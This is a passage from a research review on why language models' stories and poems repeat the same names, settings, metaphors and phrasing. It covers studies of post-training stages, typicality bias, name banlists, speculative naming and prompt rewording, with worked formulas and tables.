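| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

"Elias" is about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in the novels. The three names are much more common in the post-training fiction than in the other sources, but still far rarer than in what the models write. Of the 78,958 post-training stories, 3,053 (3.9%) contain any of the eleven words. In a test of the program that identified fiction, about a quarter of the passages it labelled as fiction were something else, so the true percentage could be somewhat higher, but nowhere near 88.3%.

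Only OLMo is known to have trained on this data, so its stories provide the best comparison. OLMo uses Elara most often, then Elias, then Mara, and the three names have the same order in the post-training fiction. Three names would match in order by chance one time in six, and the professions do not match. "Mayor" is the most common of the seven professions in the post-training fiction, but OLMo writes about keepers and librarians more often than mayors.

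The counts show that OLMo does not reproduce the overall frequencies in its training data. They do not rule out a more specific kind of imitation, because most of the post-training stories answer requests quite unlike "Write a story". About three-quarters of them come from WildChat, the public log of conversations with ChatGPT, or from datasets based on it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* describes a WildChat user who asked for a story in which Meredith Lexington, a news editor from Los Angeles, buys a scarf, and which also includes Andrew Bennett, a journalist from Brooklyn. Because the user had already named these characters, the model would not name them Elias.

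Suppose, using invented figures, that only 2,000 of the 78,958 stories answered a request as bare as "Write a story", and that half of those 2,000 contained one of the eleven words. Half the examples OLMo learned from for bare requests would then have contained one of the words, even though the words were rare in the data as a whole. Hamilton and Mimno found that the stories with these words covered many topics but were concentrated in generic fiction, which is consistent with this possibility. Counting the words only in answers to bare requests would test it.

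Even if OLMo learned its names from WildChat, that would not explain where ChatGPT, which wrote the stories in that log, got them.

### The "safe story" hypothesis

The eleven words become more common in the later stages of OLMo's post-training. They appear in 3.0% of the stories used as example answers, 8.0% of those in the preference data and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers. Preference data consists of pairs of answers, one marked as better, and Hamilton and Mimno counted only the better ones. If the rejected answers contain the words just as often, training on these pairs would not particularly encourage the model to use them.

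The researchers speculate that such training leads models to favour the safest stories in their training data. Much of OLMo's post-training fiction is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons. Some of it has adult content or crude humour, but OLMo does not typically write inappropriate material. A story about a kindly lighthouse keeper is inoffensive and infringes no copyright, which might be why models that avoid riskier material produce it.

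Hamilton and Mimno leave this idea to future work. It may explain why the stories are harmless, but not why they are about lighthouses, since many harmless stories have other settings. A direct test would be to repeat OLMo's post-training without the 3,053 stories and see whether the lighthouses disappear. Until someone does that, Gizmodo goes too far in saying that the researchers attribute the problem to specific datasets.

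The words may also become more common in future training data. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*, the software engineer Daniel May found almost no Google searches for "Elias Thorne" before late 2025 and a sharp rise in early 2026. The name now appears in self-published books and on YouTube. The novels in Hamilton and Mimno's comparison all predate ChatGPT, but a similar collection from 2026 might include characters named Elias.

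### Measuring how often names recur

Names are easier to count than plots, which makes them useful for testing remedies. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German from 20 models, counting versions with and without reasoning or image input as separate models. Each story generally had to include five pictured or listed items in a fixed order, so the requests were much less open than "Write a story".

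To measure concentration, the researchers calculated the probability that two characters, drawn at random from a model's stories, have the same name. If name i belongs to cᵢ of N characters, then

probability of a match = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

If ten characters include four Elaras, two Eliases and four people with unique names, the probability that two characters picked at random share a name is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or about 16%. One divided by this probability is roughly an effective number of names, a measure that gives extra weight to common names.

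The average across the models was about 7%, equivalent to about 14 equally common names. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest probability, at 18.8%, or the equivalent of about five names. Its most common name was Elias, as in the lighthouse study, even though the prompts and most of the languages were different. GPT-5.4 Nano's most common names were Mira and Mara, so GPT-5.4-Mini was not the only model that favored Mara.

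The study has no stories written by people, so it compares the models' character names with official records of names. The comparison shows at least that the models are not copying what parents choose. Leo was the most popular name for babies born in France in 2020, with 0.7% of births, but 16.6% of the named characters in the models' French stories are called Leo.

### What replaces a suppressed name

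When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave each model a list of its 20 most common names and told it not to use them, new favourites appeared. The table shows the top name for five models and the number of characters with that name in about 200 stories.

| Model | Without a list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Elias, 75 | Zorion and Thalric, 19 each |
| Qwen 3.6 | Elara, 74 | Zog, 30 |
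| Gemma 3 | Tiber, 68 | Hemlock, 44 |
| Ministral 3 | Elias, 30 | Veyra, 42 |
| Llama 3.3 | Abenteurer, 4 | Zorvath, 78 |

The researchers call this the balloon effect, because squeezing the distribution in one place makes it bulge in another. Llama 3.3 is the most extreme case. It normally leaves most of its characters unnamed (*Abenteurer* is just German for "adventurer"), but the list of forbidden names apparently led it to name them, and it repeatedly used Zorvath or Zephyrine.

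With Llama excluded, the banlist removed more than three-quarters of the concentration in names. The banned names' contribution to the probability of a match fell from 7.0 percentage points to 0.2, while that of other names rose from about 0.2 points to 1.4. Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that banlists merely displace the concentration, but their own figures show that only a small part of it moved to other names.

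A better objection is that the replacements are strange. The researchers looked up the characters' names in official records for each language. With the banlist, the share of names found in those records fell from 52% to 20% in the English stories and from 43% to 9% in the German stories.

### Remedies for repeated names

The next table compares the banlist with other methods. The middle column shows how much each method changes the probability that two characters have the same name, from a baseline of about 7%.

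| Method | Change, percentage points | English names found in US records |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | – | 52% |
| Ask the model to avoid clichéd names | +1.1 | 46% |
| Forbid 20 names | −5.1 | 20% |
| Write the story first, then name the characters | −4.3 | 39% |
| Have a reviewer reject overused names | −6.0 | 38% |
| Draw from five proposed sets of names | −6.2 | 43% |
| Do the same, but reject overused names | −6.7 | 44% |

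Asking for less clichéd names did not reduce repetition, and the small increase was not statistically significant. Turning on reasoning did not reduce it either. Repetition was slightly higher with reasoning in the four model families that offer both modes.

The last two methods are versions of what the researchers call speculative naming. The model first writes the story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names and states a probability for each. In the simpler version, a program draws one set according to those probabilities. In the strictest version, the program also keeps count of the names in earlier stories, compares them with the names the model uses most often, and takes the most probable set in which every name has a share below 2%. A milder version multiplies each set's probability by exp(−λs), where s is the sum of the names' shares and λ sets the strength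 of the penalty. If λ is 10 and s is 0.2, the set becomes about one-seventh as likely (exp(−2) = 0.14) before the program rescales the probabilities.

Most of the improvement comes from asking for several sets, which reduced the probability of a match by 89% even without a count. But this method keeps no record of earlier output, so some favourites remain common. In 209 stories by one Qwen model, Elara was the most common name throughout, given to 9–12% of the characters. Adding the count brought the total reduction to 95%, and Elara soon stopped being the most common name. The strictest version uses 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request.

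The 95% figure looks somewhat better than it should because it counts Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names. Full names like these are rare in ordinary stories but make up about 40% of the names from speculative naming. If only first names count, the strict version leaves a 1.0% chance of a match, hardly better than the reviewer's 1.1%. Three readers, one of them a researcher on the project, also compared pairs of stories without knowing which method was used. A majority had a preference in only eight pairs, and found the strict version's names more natural in six of them. That is too few pairs for a firm conclusion.

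Changing the names also does little to make the stories more varied, because characters with different names can still have the same adventures. Without the five required items, the stories became more alike however the characters were named, and mean cosine similarity rose from 0.271 to 0.312.

### A million poems

OLMo 3.1 began a haiku about incarceration with "Cold stone walls confine". Llama 3.2, from a different developer, began its haiku on the same subject with "Cold steel walls confine". Both lines are from a collection by Matthews and Hamilton, who combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects to make 3,720 assignments. For each assignment, 19 models wrote one request apiece, so that the results wouldn't depend on one person's wording. Then 16 models answered all the requests, producing over 1.1 million poems.

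For every model, form and subject, the researchers calculated the poems' average Jaccard similarity, which is the share of distinct content words that two texts have in common. Haiku were the most alike, at 0.159, and couplets the least, at 0.082. The other forms fell between 0.10 and 0.136. Among the models, the two smallest versions of Qwen3 scored highest, at 0.148, and the two OLMo models lowest, at about 0.097.

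A similarity of 0.159 means that two haiku with eight content words each share about two of them, and one of those may well be the subject, since the request named it. This overlap is less dramatic than the recurring lighthouses, but every model's poems shared more words with each other than poems drawn from a random mixture of models did. Each model therefore has its own tendencies in word choice, beyond what the form and subject impose.

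Some words are common in every model's poems, while others are common in only one model family. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the smallest Ministral model used it in 65%. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26–53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems.

Openings and titles also repeat. Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". The requests asked for no titles, but many poems had one. "The Weight of Light" is the title of 1,219 poems by 11 models.

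### Large stocks of words and rhymes

Matthews and Hamilton found thousands of different rhymes in each model's poems, although they had suspected that the models knew only a handful. They used a pronouncing dictionary to find rhymes at the ends of nearby lines. Qwen3 4B, which had the fewest, rhymed 3,794 different words in 9,817 different pairs, while Gemma 3 27B used 20,077 pairs. Larger models generally had more rhymes, with a correlation of at least 0.72 between the number of parameters and the number of rhyming words or pairs.

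But the models rarely used most of these rhymes. The most common 1% of pairs accounted for 31–50% of all rhymes, depending on the model, and the most common 1% of content words accounted for 46–62% of all content-word occurrences. In 1,442 human-written poems from the Poetry Foundation's website, the figures were 12% for rhymes and 25% for content words.

This is the only human comparison in the study, and the researchers acknowledge its weaknesses. The human poems are published work and, unlike the models' poems, are not balanced by form or subject. There are also only about 1,400 of them, against some 70,000 per model. This affects the percentages because a larger collection contains more rare words, so its top 1% includes more words and covers more of the text.

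The size of this effect can be estimated with Zipf's law, a standard approximation. Under Zipf's law, the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The most common 1% of words then make up 53% of a text with 10,000 different words and 60% of one with 50,000. That difference is too small to explain the gap between 25% and 46–62% for content words. The comparison is less reliable for rhymes, because most pairs in a small collection may occur only once, in which case the top 1% can't cover much of it. Drawing 1,442 poems at random from each model would remove this problem.

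The models that wrote the poems were also small. All had downloadable weights and between 3 billion and 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial chatbots. The lighthouse study includes commercial models, but only inexpensive ones.

### Ability and default use

Matthews and Hamilton call the models lazy, meaning that they can produce varied poems but usually don't. This is possible because a model can give unusual choices a low probability. Suppose a model gives a certain name to the hero of one story in a thousand. Someone who asks for ten stories has only a 1% chance of seeing that name, while a researcher who collects 5,000 will see it about five times. A large experiment can therefore reveal both a strong default and a long list of alternatives that ordinary users almost never see.

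The large vocabularies in the poems are weaker evidence of ability than they seem. The requests covered 248 subjects, and each subject brings its own words, so a model may use "cell" and "warden" only because someone asked about prison. The vocabularies show that models can vary their poems when the requests vary, but not that they could write many different poems about one subject. Some of the rare words are also errors. Qwen3 models wrote "unrelentless" in 20 poems, and OLMo wrote "donsystem", apparently in place of "don't".

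The experiment on names is a more direct test because it varied how names were chosen but kept the same kind of story. The models could produce hundreds of other names. Asking them for several suggestions gave a more natural selection than forbidding their favourites, which produced names such as Zog and Zorvath.

Nobody has yet done the same for whole plots, but the lighthouse collection could help. About 2% of its stories, or 400 of the 20,000, contain none of the 61 most common words. The models wrote these stories in response to the same bare requests as the rest, so reading them would show whether the plot also changes when a model departs from its usual names and settings.

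## What changes between a base model and a chatbot

The words "Elias" and "lighthouse" become more common in the later stages of OLMo's post-training data, but these counts do not show how training changes the model. Researchers can test this directly when a developer publishes versions of one model from before, during and after post-training. Most such comparisons find that the chatbot's answers are more alike than the base model's. Their results differ on which stage causes this and on whether the base model's most common choices were already the same.

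### Three stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The developer collects requests with example answers, and training raises the probability of each word in those answers. The model learns to answer requests, but it also learns what the examples tend to be about. If one chatbot wrote most of the examples, the model may pick up that chatbot's most common plots as well as its politeness.

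Next, a person or another model compares two answers to a request, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate reward model to predict the judges' choices, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the compared pairs. Either method can make the output less varied if judges keep choosing the more conventional of two stories.

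Finally, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. In mathematics and programming, software can check whether an answer is right, so this stage is often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Software can't check the quality of a poem this way, so any effect on poetry is likely to be indirect.

### The reward formula

A model that maximized reward and nothing else would give its highest-scoring answer every time. Developers therefore commonly add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and training maximizes

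average reward − β × KL(new ‖ old)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This requires r(y) − β ln(new(y)/old(y)) to be the same for every answer y, where r(y) is its reward. Rearranging gives

new(y) ∝ old(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

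*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation and describes the result as tilting the old probabilities by the reward.

Suppose a model has three ways to open a story. If the first has a reward 0.2 higher than the others and β is 0.1, its old probability is multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4.

| Opening | Old probability | Reward | Old × exp(reward/β) | New probability |
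|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lighthouse | 0.40 | 0.2 | 2.96 | 0.83 |
| A bakery | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| A bus station | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

A small advantage in reward more than doubles the lighthouse's share, and the effective number of openings falls from 2.97 to 1.77. With a stronger penalty (β = 1), the lighthouse's share would rise only to 0.45.

If the three openings had equal rewards, their probabilities would not change. This kind of reward training therefore narrows a choice between equally good stories only if the reward favours one for some other reason. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure toward a single answer, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

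### Typicality bias

One candidate for that other reason is familiarity. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before and text that is easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the people who rate chatbot answers have the same tendency, which they call typicality bias. They write the reward as

r(y) = true quality + α ln old(y)

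where old(y) is the base model's probability for the answer, a stand-in for how typical the text is. Substituting this into the reward formula gives, for answers of equal quality,

new(y) ∝ old(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which works like lowering the temperature to 1/γ, but for whole answers instead of single words. If α equals β, the probabilities of the three openings go from 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 to 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26, even if all three are equally good.

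To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which raters scored answers for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model to measure typicality, and at 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

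This is good evidence that raters favour typical answers from assistants, but weaker evidence about fiction. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more typical. The researchers also estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average, γ for an answer of N tokens is 1 + α/(βN). If we also treat the rating scale as the reward scale, α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 give a γ of 1.57 for a 10-token metaphor but only 1.01 for a 500-token story. The bias might then explain repeated metaphors much better than repeated plots.

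Their own experiment also shows that preferences can't be the whole explanation. They had Tulu 3 70B, a public chatbot built on Meta's Llama 3.1, continue poems at each stage of its training. They measured diversity as one minus the mean cosine similarity. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the total fall happened by the end of SFT, before the model learned from any preferences.

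### Three routes from OLMo 3

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 along three routes from the same base model. The Think route produces a model that reasons before it answers, and the Instruct route produces one that answers directly. Both routes use SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The third route, RL-Zero, skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning to the base model.

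The researchers gave 13 versions of the model 15 kinds of task, from arithmetic to stories, and collected 16 answers to each prompt. The table shows how much semantic diversity each stage removed or restored, measured by embeddings and expressed as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
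| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think's loss of variety happens almost entirely during SFT, while Instruct has a second large drop at DPO. The two routes use the same methods in the same order, so the methods alone can't explain the difference. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to the training data. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the 2.3 million example answers for Think. The examples for Instruct came from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT.

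Instruct's SFT starts from the Think model after Think's own SFT, so the comparison is less clean than one between two parallel routes. Instruct's 38% loss is what remained after its SFT restored some of the diversity that Think's SFT had removed. This strengthens the argument in one way, because the same method narrowed the output with one dataset and widened it with another. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that SFT can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and the data. But the Think and Instruct datasets differ in format and subject as well as in the number of sources, and nobody varied the number of sources alone.

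The data also seem to affect when diversity falls more than how far, since both routes end with little more than a third of the diversity they started with. This may be why earlier studies attributed the loss to different stages. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, the opposite of what happened on the Think route.

On story prompts from Reddit, the base model's 16 answers were equivalent to 6.9 distinct ones by the Vendi Score, while the final Think and Instruct models' answers were equivalent to about 2.6. Yet a model judge preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of its comparisons, as the reward formula predicts when no reward depends on story quality.

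A measure of word variety alone would have suggested that diversity increased. On the same story prompts, a score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the average distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The reasoning itself did not cause the narrowing. When the researchers made the Think models answer without reasoning, diversity hardly changed on most tasks, though it rose slightly for stories, by 0.046.

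### Stories that begin "Once upon a time"

The OLMo comparison uses one size of model. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compares base and chat versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 in four sizes each, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every story began with "Once upon a time". A language model labelled each story with single words for eight features, including the main character's name, the location, the genre and the imagery. The researchers calculated the entropy of the labels, which is higher when the stories vary more.

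Larger base models wrote more varied stories, as one might expect from models that have learned more about the world, but larger chat models generally wrote less varied ones. Asking a chat model to brainstorm first, or to write several stories in one conversation, made its stories more varied, though still less so than the base models' stories. When the Llama models wrote several stories per conversation, diversity stayed roughly constant as model size increased.

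Springer and colleagues think larger models lose more variety because they fit the post-training examples more closely. In their own training runs, the models that predicted the examples best wrote the least varied stories, and adding more examples reduced variety further. They also varied the data, using about 200,000 synthetic stories with 5, 14 or 48 equally common topics. After ordinary SFT, models trained on more varied topics wrote stories with more varied topics. This is stronger evidence that the data affects variety than the OLMo routes provide, because the researchers controlled the number of topics.

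Their remedy separates choosing what to write about from the writing itself. During initial training, each passage follows short tags for features such as its topic, setting and characters. During SFT, the example answers have tags too, but the model isn't trained to predict them, so it should keep the broad range of tags it learned earlier. When someone asks for a story, the model first generates tags and then a story to match. One story began with the tags "Baghdad" and "Mir Hussein", while a conventionally trained model wrote about a girl named Alice with a heart as vast as the ocean.

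| Model size | Base model | Ordinary SFT | SFT with tags | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The middle columns are entropies, and the researchers quote the 85%, the best of the three results. Accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary SFT on average. The method is hard to adopt because much of the benefit disappears unless the tags are present from the start of training. It also has not been tested on models of the size people use. These small models don't reproduce the trend that prompted the work, since diversity after ordinary SFT was about the same at 0.6 billion and 2.5 billion parameters.

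*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a method that can start from an existing base model. The researchers subtract the base model's parameters from the chatbot's, train the base model further on creative writing, and then add back only a fraction of the difference. They choose the fraction so that the model can follow instructions again while keeping as much variety as possible.

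### Theme, emotion and style

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens within a story as well as across stories. They gave the first 40% to 90% of human-written stories to four versions of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo (base, SFT, DPO and RLVR) and compared the models' continuations with the original endings. The stories came from the *New Yorker*, writing workshops and StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish.

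For theme, they measured the distance in meaning between each sentence and the next, then how uneven those distances were. A story that stays on one subject and then changes abruptly gets a high score. On *New Yorker* stories, people scored 0.105, the base model 0.096 and the final model 0.081. About a third of the gap between people and the final model was therefore present before post-training.

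For emotion, a program classified every sentence. The table shows three of its categories for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Emotion | People | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

Li and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that the final model is further from people than the base model on each of these measures. Conflict is 27 percentage points above the human level in the base model and 12.5 points below it in the final model. The final model is also closer to people on surprise, and the two are about equally far off on neutral sentences. Post-training changed the writing from melodramatic to subdued and, if anything, brought it nearer to human levels.

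The results for style are clearer. Style varied six times as much across the base model's continuations as across the human endings, while the final model's continuations varied only half as much as the human endings. Some of the base model's variety was presumably erratic writing. Among five continuations of the same opening, variation in style fell to 83% of the base model's level after SFT and to about 40% after the later stages. Preference training did more of the narrowing here than in the Think model, although style and meaning may narrow at different stages.

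The gap also depends on which writers the models are compared with. The models' share of sentences of conflict or surprise was about 21 percentage points below the human share for *New Yorker* stories, but only about 6 points below it for StoryStar. The StoryStar writers had no editor to satisfy, so they are the closest of the three groups to spontaneous writers. But they wrote whole stories, while the models had to continue a story someone else had started.

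### The uncertainty gap

In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) studied the same question by measuring predictability. Sui had 28 models each write the next sentence of a professional story, then calculated the sentence's average −ln P per token under that model, which is higher for less predictable text. Sui used the same model to score the human author's sentence. The human sentence scored between 2.0 and 3.9 times as high, depending on the model.

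The ratio was between 2.07 and 2.33 for every base model. Post-training often raised it, most of all for Google's Gemma 3 4B, where it went from 2.21 to 3.90 on *New Yorker* stories. But it fell slightly for Llama 3.1 8B (2.17 to 2.13) and Mistral Small (2.12 to 2.07), so a chatbot is not always much more predictable than its base model.

These ratios do not mean that people write with two to four times as much uncertainty. The two averages measure different things:

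surprise at the model's own text = uncertainty of the model

surprise at human text = uncertainty of people + KL(people ‖ model)

The extra term reflects how much the model's probabilities differ from those of human writing. Suppose there are four possible next sentences. The model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and people use them with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.45. The two sets of probabilities are equally spread out, yet the ratio is 2.7 because people mostly write the sentences to which the model gives low probability. The same could happen with any writer.

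Scoring stories with an outside model avoids part of this problem. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two small model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write short stories before and after post-training, and had each family score the other's. Stories written after post-training were 7–9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24–25% less for Zephyr. So post-training makes stories more predictable, though by much less than a ratio of 3.9 might suggest. The study did not compare the models' stories with stories written by people.

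Creative writing was also similar to other genres by Sui's basic measure. Among chat models, the ratio was 3.11 for creative writing, 3.07 for essays and 3.31 for news. The clearest difference was that models relied more heavily on the preceding text in stories than in essays or news. Sui writes in the abstract that the gap "strongly correlates to writing quality", but surprise did not reliably indicate better writing, since its average correlation with an automatic quality score was only 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model text.

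### New phrases and useful variety

Some studies find that post-training makes writing more original. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures novelty by combining the fraction of word sequences in a model's output that never appeared in its training data with a quality score from GPT-4o. In one task, writing a single line of poetry, 41% of the five-word sequences from the base version of OLMo 7B were new, compared with 71% from the chat version. The quality score also rose, from 0.39 to 0.62 out of 1.

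The result is compatible with greater sameness because the researchers compared one answer per prompt with the training data, not with other answers. The experiment also covers only one pair of models. The base model needed five examples in its prompt to do the task, while the chat version could follow the instruction.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, did compare answers to the same prompt, but discounted the bad ones. For creative writing, each pair of answers gets the score

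quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity)

with all three values between 0 and 1. As an invented example, two base-model stories with a quality of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.3 score 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.11. Two chatbot stories with a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.7 score 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.19. The chatbot wins although its stories are much more alike.

On 100 Reddit story prompts, models with preference training did better on this measure than base models or models with SFT alone. Shypula and colleagues found the reason in a parallel test on computer programs, where software can check whether a program runs. Preference training made the working programs more alike, but the models wrote so many more of them that their total variety increased.

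This way of counting makes sense for someone who wants ten usable stories and would throw away the incoherent ones. But it makes the result depend heavily on the judge, because doubling both quality scores quadruples the total. GPT-4.1-mini scored the stories, and model judges often rate chatbot prose higher than people do, so some of the advantage may come from the judge's bias.

### Metaphors from base models

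The most direct challenge to blaming post-training comes from *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026), which tested three base models with different prompts for metaphors. Given the plain opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a variety of things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the same words followed "Sure! Happy to help.", Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. OLMo 3 compared it to a thief in 85% of its answers, and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 76%. For hope, Qwen3's most common metaphor was a lighthouse, at 34%.

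Although none of these models had been through post-training, a few polite words in the prompt were enough to make them strongly favour one answer. This helps explain why studies disagree about how varied base models are. Base models produce varied text from a bare opening, but may be almost as repetitive as a chatbot when the prompt makes them sound like an assistant. The task matters too, because a model can learn well-worn metaphors for time from ordinary text, while a request for a story has no equally obvious answer.

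Fortier and colleagues also ran their own SFT on Llama's base model, using 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that avoided the test topics and the usual images for them. The model still used certain images most often for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, which it could not have copied from the examples. When they added a single metaphor comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt the comparison and wrote about rivers in 48% of its answers.

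Their conclusion that SFT can reveal and amplify sameness but not introduce it is too strong, because the model learned an implausible metaphor for time once the data contained five to seven copies of it. Real post-training data can repeat an idea far more often than that.

The base models may also have learned the habit from chatbots. Text collected from the web since late 2022 includes chatbot answers, and "Sure! Happy to help." is the kind of phrase that precedes them. The researchers did not examine the initial training data, but they suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because it was trained on more text of this kind.

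Even if the favourites start in the base model, post-training does more than make them more common. Fortier and colleagues compared Llama's base model, their own SFT version and Meta's chatbot, and found that the most common metaphor for a topic sometimes changed from one model to the next. If typicality bias were the only influence, the base model's most common metaphor would have stayed in first place and become more common.

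## What changes when the prompt is reworded or lengthened

Base models repeated themselves much more once the prompt made them sound like an assistant. Chatbots also respond to changes in a prompt, so the bare requests in the earlier experiments may explain some of the sameness. Researchers have tried four remedies that don't require retraining the model: rewording the request, adding context or random material, asking for several answers at once, and raising the temperature.

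### Six prompts for a metaphor

Paraphrasing a request has little effect on how alike the answers are, as Jiang and colleagues found. Schaeffer and colleagues tested rewordings that change what the prompt asks for. Their 15 models wrote 50 metaphors about each of the 12 topics for each of six prompts:

1. "Write a metaphor about" the topic, with nothing added
2. the same request for a "creative" metaphor
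3. a request for an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés
4. a request to take inspiration from an unexpected domain, with bonus points for creativity
5. the plain request, after telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery
6. a request to consider what most language models would write and then do something different

The researchers fixed the five rewordings in advance, so they could not select the ones that happened to work. Their main measure was effective rank, which describes how many directions a set of embeddings spreads out in. A program finds the separate directions in which the embeddings vary and the share pᵢ of the total variation along each one. Then

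effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Effective rank uses the same formula as the effective number of themes, applied to directions instead of themes. It is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 10 if the variation is spread equally over ten.

The poet prompt had the largest effect. The table gives averages over the 12 topics.

| Measure | Plain prompt | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, one model's answers | 17.4 | 28.9 |
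| Effective rank, all models' answers together | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Mean distance, all models' answers together | 0.341 | 0.443 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |
| Share of the most common idea, among answers with a recognized idea | 48% | 34% |

All five rewordings raised effective rank on average. Longer answers do not explain the gains, since the poet prompt's answers were about a quarter shorter than the plain prompt's. Most of the new variety was within each model, because the distance between different models' average answers fell by 3–12% under four of the five rewordings, including the poet prompt.

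### More directions without more ideas

Effective rank nearly tripled, but the rise in the number of ideas was not statistically significant. Both results can be true because the two metrics measure different things.

Effective rank depends on the shape of the spread but not on its size, so it would stay the same if every embedding moved halfway toward the centre of the collection. With the plain prompt, answers about time were the most similar of the 12 topics by cosine similarity within a model, yet they had the second-highest effective rank. They stayed close to the river image but differed in many small ways. Asking for startling imagery could add more small differences in vocabulary and sentence structure without changing the idea. That cannot be the poet prompt's only effect, because the mean distance between answers also rose by 30%.

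The count of ideas has the opposite weakness of missing rare ones. The researchers kept only ideas that appeared in at least ten of 100 answers, as in the earlier comparison of topics. The share of answers with no recognized idea rose from 20% with the plain prompt to 39–45% with the two rewordings they tested this way, the poet prompt and the one about other language models.

This rule can hide a large change in variety. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 answers to the plain prompt include 40 about rivers, 20 about thieves, 20 about sculptors and 20 with ideas that occur only once. After rewording, 20 are about rivers, 20 about thieves, 20 about sculptors and 40 have ideas that occur only once. The effective number rises from 6.9 to 16.6 if the rare ideas are included, but only from 2.8 to 3.0 if they are left out.

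Nobody knows how many of the unrecognized answers in the real experiment contained new ideas and how many were merely hard to label. The test was also weak, because it used only whether the count rose or fell for each of 12 topics. The smallest p-value was 0.39, which a rise in eight topics and a fall in four would give. The best-supported result is therefore the fall in the most common idea's share. The researchers did not test whether the metaphors were any good.

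### Model, prompt and chance

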